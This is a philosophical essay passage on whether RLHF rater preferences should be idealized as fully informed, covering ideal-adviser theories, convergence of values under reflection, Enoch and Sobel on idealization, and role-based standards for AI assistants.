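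Suppose a couple who love travelling ask a chatbot whether to have a child. They don't know what having one would be like for them. If they have a child, they will find out, but they may also come to care much less about travel, and they will judge the chatbot's advice as parents. If they stayed childless, they would also learn things and might be just as glad of their choice, so we can't treat the parents as simply better informed.

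*Well-Being and Changing Preferences* argues that a life should be judged by how the person feels about it while living it, not by how they would have felt about it had they never lived it. This gives the right answer for Derek, who longed to be a poet but would have hated the life. It doesn't help the couple if they would be happy either way. It would also count in favour of turning Bob into a conspiracy theorist, since he loves being one after the change.

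Railton's adviser is supposed to handle such cases by wanting things for the actual person. But Shemmer describes an adviser who undergoes a religious conversion while becoming fully informed. The evidence permits the conversion but doesn't require it. The adviser then wants the actual person to convert too, and that person, who has none of the adviser's new convictions, can reasonably refuse.

Shemmer argues more generally that wanting something for another person isn't the same as wanting what is good for them. John may want his neighbour to clean their shared path more often only because he would like a clean path. An adviser whose goals have changed is in a similar position. We could require the adviser to be benevolent, but that means wanting what is good for someone, which is what the theory was supposed to define.

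Shemmer tries a different requirement, that the adviser be able to justify the advice to someone the actual person has good reason to trust. This would rule out the conversion. But Shemmer argues that even the best interpretation of Railton's theory still fails to match what people ordinarily mean by well-being.

### Would everyone end up in the same place?

If well-informed people all reached the same values, these problems would matter less, because how they got there wouldn't change the result. The people who proposed these ideals don't count on such agreement. Irving and Askell expect people and cultures to go on disagreeing in reflective equilibrium. Yudkowsky says that even if Fred learned enough to design an AI, which AI he designed could depend on how events happened to go. *What I Think, If Not Why* describes the goal as finding what has most support across humanity's possible reflective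 equilibria.

*Objections to Coherent Extrapolated Volition* contrasts a forager who wants to hunt well and become chief with a computer scientist who wants to know whether a mathematical pattern dies out. The forager might share the scientist's curiosity if he learned mathematics, but the scientist might come to care about hunting after ten years with the tribe. Each could say that the other just lacked experience.

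Researchers could randomly assign similar raters to get the same information in different orders, which would provide evidence about whether one person would reach the same view by different routes. They could also give the same information to people whose views start far apart, and repeat this for long enough to see whether those views converge.

The second experiment would have to last a long time. Suppose two groups of raters judge letters to patients, and one gives candour 30% of the weight while the other gives it 70%, a gap of 40 points. In one case, each round of information and discussion removes a quarter of the remaining gap. In another, 20 points of the gap are lasting disagreement, and each round removes half of the remainder.

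| Rounds | Gap if they eventually agree | Gap if they don't |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 40 | 40 |
| 1 | 30 | 30 |
| 2 | 22.5 | 25 |
| 4 | 12.7 | 21.3 |
| 10 | 2.3 | 20.0 |

The results are identical after one round and differ by 2.5 points after two, a difference that would be hard to detect given how much individual raters' scores vary. Most experiments on discussion or reconsideration last a few hours, so they can show that information reduces disagreement, but not whether people would ever fully agree.

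The little evidence available doesn't suggest quick convergence. Reconsidering made the students' retirement choices only slightly more stable from one session to the next, and discussion brought grant reviewers closer to their own panel but not to other panels. However, participants in both studies were far from fully informed, and neither study examined the values that matter most for AI. In *AI alignment is a human problem*, Voudouris, Roberts-Gaal and colleagues list plural and contested values as one of five bottlenecks in human supervision, and say that researchers have hardly examined the cognitive and social side of the judgments that alignment depends on.

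Agreement among raters wouldn't be conclusive either, because if they all used the same assistant, they might converge on its values. Researchers would need to check that raters reached the same view with several assistants built by different people.

Partial convergence would still be useful. If raters reject an answer whatever their starting point and however they learn the facts, developers can safely give it a low score. Where informed raters still disagree, Irving and Askell recommend that an AI choose an action that is reasonable on either view, hand the question back to people, or do nothing. This advice works better for an AI that might make a catastrophic decision than for a chatbot. If someone asks a chatbot tonight whether to tell a dying parent the truth, some informed raters will think that refusing to answer is the worst choice.

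### Why correct the rater at all?

The philosopher David Enoch asked a more basic question in "Why Idealize?" (2005). We replace a watch's flat battery because the watch is supposed to track the time, which doesn't depend on the watch. If the time were whatever the watch showed, the watch could never be wrong, even with a flat battery, and we'd have no such reason to replace the battery.

If the ratings people would give when fully informed are better because they track something else, such as whether an answer helps the user, developers should say what that is. But if an answer is good only because a rater prefers it, it's unclear why the informed preference should replace the one the rater already has.

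Sobel (2009), in *Subjectivism and Idealization*, defends correcting people's preferences without assuming that there is anything for those preferences to track. In one example, a woman desperately wants to marry her high-school sweetheart and doesn't know that they are incompatible. The marriage she imagines isn't available, and she needs information to find out how she feels about the real one. Enoch replied to Sobel in *Idealizing Still Not Off the Hook*.

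Sobel's defence seems right for ordinary information gaps. Fred wanted the diamond, and the customer who bought the wrong television wanted 8K resolution, so correcting them serves a desire they already had. The defence is harder to extend to Fred's hatred of Steve, because Fred isn't mistaken about what killing Steve would be like. To overrule him, we have to prefer the Fred who hates less. Fred's wish to be free of hatred gives us some reason to do so. If he had no such wish, his preferences would give us no reason to correct him, but most of us would still want to stop him.

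### Judging an assistant by its role

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues accept that ratings track something other than preferences, namely whether a response is a good one of its kind. RLHF raters usually answer questions such as how well a response follows the instructions or whether it is harmful, not what they want for themselves. Their ratings are evidence of what people expect from an assistant. Developers should therefore aim at the standards for the AI's role, and use preferences as one way of learning them.

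People can agree about what a role requires while wanting different things. Two referees who support opposing teams can agree that a tackle was a foul. Two raters who disagree about whether to build the tram line may agree that a briefing for the council must mention the condition on passenger numbers. The purpose of a briefing gives them a reason to count the omission heavily, and no fact about trams could give them that reason.

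Zhi-Xuan and colleagues suggest standards for a general assistant. It shouldn't be too sure it knows what the user wants. When the options are incomparable, it should help the user make an informed choice without pretending that one is better. This standard suits both the woman considering the convent and the couple considering a child. The assistant should let the user's values change through experience and reflection without manipulating them. It should also respect other people, so it may try to calm someone who wants to hurt another person in anger, and refuse a direct request to do harm.

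Zhi-Xuan and colleagues regard informed preferences as a partial solution. They work when someone changes their mind by learning or reasoning, but not when their values drift or when they have learned to want little because they never had much. In these cases, the later preferences aren't better informed than the earlier ones, so choosing between them requires some other standard.

They want the people affected to negotiate the standards, instead of developers averaging everyone's preferences. If most users said they would enjoy a chatbot that reproduces copyrighted stories, averaging would favor it. Negotiated standards could give copyright holders a veto, which users might accept as fair. For judgments about harm, developers could give more weight to the people most exposed to it, partly because they often know most about it.

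This approach also has problems. People interpret words in the standards, such as "manipulating", differently, and the AI evaluators that disagreed about OpenAI's Model Spec were all applying the same written standards for an assistant. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues also acknowledge that nobody has a clear way to separate legitimate changes in values from illegitimate ones.

The people affected may also disagree. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues reply that each group can often use its own AI, if this does little harm to others, and that people have strong reasons to agree at least on minimal safety standards. They also suggest using the norms that people would agree to if they negotiated. But this has many of the same difficulties as ideal advisers, because someone has to decide what the imagined negotiators know and how long they talk. For example, landlords and tenants might quickly agree that chatbots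 shouldn't hide a tenant's rights if none of them knew which side they would be on, but landlords who did know might hold out for something else.

Existing norms can also be bad. In 1950, many employers would have said that a good secretary covers up her boss's affairs and never mentions her own ambitions. A rater who applied that standard perfectly would train an AI to do the same. Yudkowsky wanted to extrapolate people's moral growth because he expected later generations to be horrified by some practices that now seem normal. Negotiators can revise a norm once enough of them object, but revising it sooner requires someone to argue that it is wrong by some other standard.

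Some roles are also too vague to settle what a good answer is. A tutor can give a struggling student the solution or make the student work for another hour, and which is better depends on what education is for. *Positive Alignment* (2026), which builds on the role-based approach, calls for public deliberation about such questions, including which abilities AI should develop in its users and which ideas of well-being should guide it. To handle disagreement, it proposes giving communities with different ideas of a good life real authorship of the models that serve them. But parents, teachers and students in the same town may still want different tutors, and someone would have to choose which one a student uses for a given assignment.
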